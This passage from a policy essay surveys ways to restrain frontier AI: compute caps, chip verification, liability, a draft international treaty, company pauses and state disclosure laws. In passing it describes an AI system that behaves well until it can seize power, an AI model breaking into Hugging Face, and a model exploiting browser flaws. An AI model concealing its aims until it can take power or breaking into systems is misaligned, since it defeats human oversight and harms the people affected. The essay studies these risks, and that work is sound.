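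Companies do sometimes accept disadvantages without waiting for rivals to do the same. Constantin reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models during training, which required about 20% more computation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing such training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and wants developers to adopt common rules.

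### Whether harm requires a leading system

One reply is that not every unrestricted system could do irreversible harm. A weaker system would face people with better systems, so its chance of seizing power might be low even if it tried. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out. But it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

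If this reply is right, the developers at the front matter most, and many of those behind them could leave their systems unrestricted without creating an irreversible danger. However, a lagging model can still do serious damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox using about $1,000 of computation. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, so it could exploit flaws that the defenders already knew about.

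That experiment shows that the leading developers' advantage does not protect people who are slow to use what those developers have learned. However, the model was following researchers' instructions, and stealing files from a browser is far from taking control of the world. Some dangers may also depend on a fixed level of ability. A system that can design a deadly virus can still do so after another laboratory builds a better system, although better systems might help people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks.

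### Whether restricted systems can defend people

A second reply is that restricted systems can help prevent the harm. Access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model, was restricted, and the defenders who used it fixed flaws that later attackers cannot exploit. Restricting deployment to trusted users can therefore make other developers' systems less dangerous.

A defending system does not always need to be the strongest. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital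 can change its computer systems.

Better security does not stop anyone from building a dangerous system, as Yudkowsky would point out, but the defense may not have to depend on a single act. Restricted systems could find software flaws, monitor other AI systems and help researchers learn to build safer ones. In the threshold model, each of these uses could lower p, a power-seeking system's chance of success. They would have to keep lowering it as systems improved, which is Carlsmith's concern about scaling. A medical system with no knowledge of hacking would help little with this work, so developers who remove abilities may also give up some means of defense.

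### Spending a lead and losing customers

Two further replies dispute the claim that competition will push developers to abandon restrictions. One is that a leading developer can use some of its lead to be careful. If the 20% more computation needed for OpenAI's monitoring meant 20% more time, it would add 18 days to a 90-day training run. That is about a fifth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over open-weight models.

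But a company's closest rival is often another closed developer. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, with overlapping margins of error. The average gap to open-weight models was eight points. A company could therefore be months ahead of the open-weight models but able to slow down very little before falling behind its closest rivals, unless they slowed down too.

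Unsafe products can also be bad for business. Carlsmith points out that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and that customers canceled orders worth tens of billions more. Drug companies race each other to market, but regulation, legal liability and customers' expectations have kept that competition from driving down safety standards.

Developers lose sales when their products fail in ways customers can see. A house-cleaning robot that hurt cats would sell badly, so its maker would have to fix it or give up. But a system that behaved well until it had a real chance to seize power would give customers no earlier reason to stop buying it. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to adopt restrictions that prevent everyday mistakes, such as deleted files, but little commercial reason to pay for protection against rare and hidden dangers.

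### How far adoption could fall short

The number of developers that can safely leave their systems unrestricted depends on how likely each one is to cause irreversible harm. Suppose there are 20 developers, their risks are independent, and people will accept a total risk of 1%. If each unrestricted developer has a 10% chance of causing such harm, even one is too many. At 1% people can tolerate one, at 0.1% ten, and at 0.05% all 20. Nobody has good estimates of these chances, which will probably rise as systems become more capable.

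It also matters which developers hold back. Suppose only four of the 20 can build a system strong enough to be dangerous. Restraint by those four would be enough at first, even if the other 16 would not hold back. If the 16 took six months to catch up, people could use that time to repair software, improve monitoring or find a safer design. If this work succeeded, the same abilities would do less harm by the time the 16 developed them. If it failed, all 20 developers would have to hold back, and a single open-weight release could leave that decision to anyone with enough computing power to run the model.

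## Agreements and laws that would make restriction common

Restraint by some developers may not be enough, so several proposals would bind all of them by law or treaty. The strictest would cap the computing power that anyone may use to build an AI system. No government has adopted such a cap, and the American state laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

### Aguirre's three properties

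In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes barring systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an oracle, which only answers questions, can be general and intelligent without being autonomous.

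Aguirre proposes two hard limits, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computation. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first limit restricts capability, and the second restricts deployment by capping how much computation a finished system can do in a given time. Aguirre estimates that running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would need about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations. As of March 2025, nobody had trained a system with that much computation. Developers would have to report anything above a hundredth of either limit.

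Regulators could use chips to check whether the limits are being followed, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. A chip can hold a secret key that lets it sign messages, and the time it takes to reply to a server shows roughly where it is. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Manufacturers could also limit which other chips it connects to, or make it stop working unless someone keeps renewing its license.

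### Liability and the tools that remain

Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is crude, and that only a very low one would be likely to rule out AGI able to disrupt society. He therefore also proposes strict liability for systems with all three properties, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several. If one company trained a system and another hosted it, a victim could claim the full damages from either, and the companies would split the cost. Executives could face personal liability, including criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order dangerous training to stop.

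A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small in computing terms or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to build specialized systems and oracles. Personal liability also partly addresses the problem that a company can lose no more than it is worth. But lawsuits come after the harm, and Aguirre accepts that they are the wrong way to prevent a large disaster. He would also require licenses, and developers of the most capable systems would have to provide numerical safety guarantees before building them. Open-weight models would get no exemption, and regulators would assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

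Aguirre would still allow what he calls "Tool AI", including narrow scientific models, capable oracles and general systems at human level but not above it. He expects people to lose "surprisingly little". AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. A developer could split a fixed budget evenly between general training and one subject, and get a system superhuman in that subject and close to human elsewhere. Tools could also be combined, much like Drexler's services.

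Keeping the three properties apart may be harder than this suggests. Aguirre admits that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Companies already turn language models into agents, and doing so adds little to the computation used in training, so a cap on that computation would not prevent this.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and a draft treaty

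The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, including Yoshua Bengio. It does not set a technical threshold or provide for inspectors or penalties. Critics of such bans object that nobody can say exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins.

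The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the 10²⁴ limit, so nobody could train models on that scale again, though people could keep using existing ones.

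The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and keep large groups of them in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Aguirre's figures for chip speed, 16 H100s running at full capacity would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²², so the rule is much better at preventing very large secret runs than medium-sized ones.

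Better methods can also make a fixed threshold obsolete. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about seven and a half years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data center.

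A country that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, visa bans and controls on its supply of chips. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt that country's work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that they did not enforce elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

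### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development rather than halting it. He argues that a general halt is infeasible, would forgo great benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He announced three restraints by Anthropic in the essay in November 2026. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

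The pretraining delay postpones a gain in capability, while the other two measures restrict deployment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have affected the price.

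*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the estimate, thinks its model slightly understates the figure. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help. In a hypothetical case where the next model would make research 5% faster, getting it 42 days late would set the company back by 5% of 42 days, or about two days.

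A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the 60 to 90 day waits Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

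All these figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also measure only the delay to capabilities. Six weeks spent protecting a model's parameters from theft could be worth much more than a three-day delay, if the work succeeds.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China.

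### What governments have done

American state laws have gone further than federal ones, but they place few direct restrictions on AI. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

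These are disclosure requirements, and neither sets a maximum capability or a list of forbidden uses. They could still encourage restriction, because outsiders can check the safeguards a company publishes. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and non-binding. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the British Parliament. No government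 has enacted such a ban.

The British government is seeking an international agreement called the Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. The first aim could lead to limits on autonomy and the last to limits on who may use a system, but so far the proposal sets neither and does not cap capability. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

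Amodei's proposed American law would be stronger than any of these. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The government could block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that existing liability should remain. That liability is based on fault, so it would be weaker than the liability Aguirre wants for the most dangerous systems.

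| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds | How others check | What a defector faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's proposal | Capability and running speed | Developers in participating countries | Records and locks on chips, audits | Disabled chips, lawsuits, possible prosecution |
| Draft treaty | Size of training runs, some research | Ideally every country | Inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | Sanctions, loss of chips, disruption |
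| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's measures | Timing of training, release and internal use | Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company | Damage to its reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | Models that outpace their safeguards, use in AI research | Frontier companies in the United States | Mandatory tests, evaluators | A government block |
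| White House accord | No set capability or use | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal and outside audits | No legal penalty |
| Manchester Compact | No set capability or use so far | Countries that agree to it | Independent experts | Not yet settled |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No set capability or use | Large developers covered by each law | Published frameworks, incident reports | Fines |

### Objections and the proposers' replies

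Verification is easiest for large clusters of specialized chips and gets harder as hardware improves. Aguirre expects a fixed cap to cover smaller clusters over time, perhaps even single chips, which would bring many more owners under the rules. He argues that an imperfect cap would still provide valuable time. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. A speed limit also requires deciding what counts as one system. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, might each stay under the limit but exceed it as a group.

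Control over chips could also concentrate power. Whoever renewed the chips' licenses could shut down a competitor or a political opponent. Aguirre suggests requiring approval from several independent authorities and giving them only usage data, not access to the models. He admits the scheme resembles nationalizing computation, but prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues would initially give the United States and China control of their treaty's governing council. They accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present race creates more.

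The biggest drawback may be lost benefits. Amodei entered AI because he expected it to speed up medicine, and a long halt could delay treatments that would save lives. Aguirre agrees that this is a real drawback but argues that people can develop superintelligence later if they learn to do it safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster. He says almost everyone would still receive the benefits. People who are already seriously ill may not live that long, so his argument depends on how much Tool AI can help them in the meantime.

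A country that expects others to cheat on an agreement has a reason to cheat first. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and therefore not worth having, because major powers have rarely let others stop them from developing a technology they strongly wanted. Scher and colleagues rely more on inspection and pressure. Under their proposal, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, and they expect most other countries to follow these two. Disrupting a determined country's AI program could start a conflict, but they consider that less risky than letting the race continue.

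Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. However, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. They said that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not commit their employers to slowing down if those tools become available.
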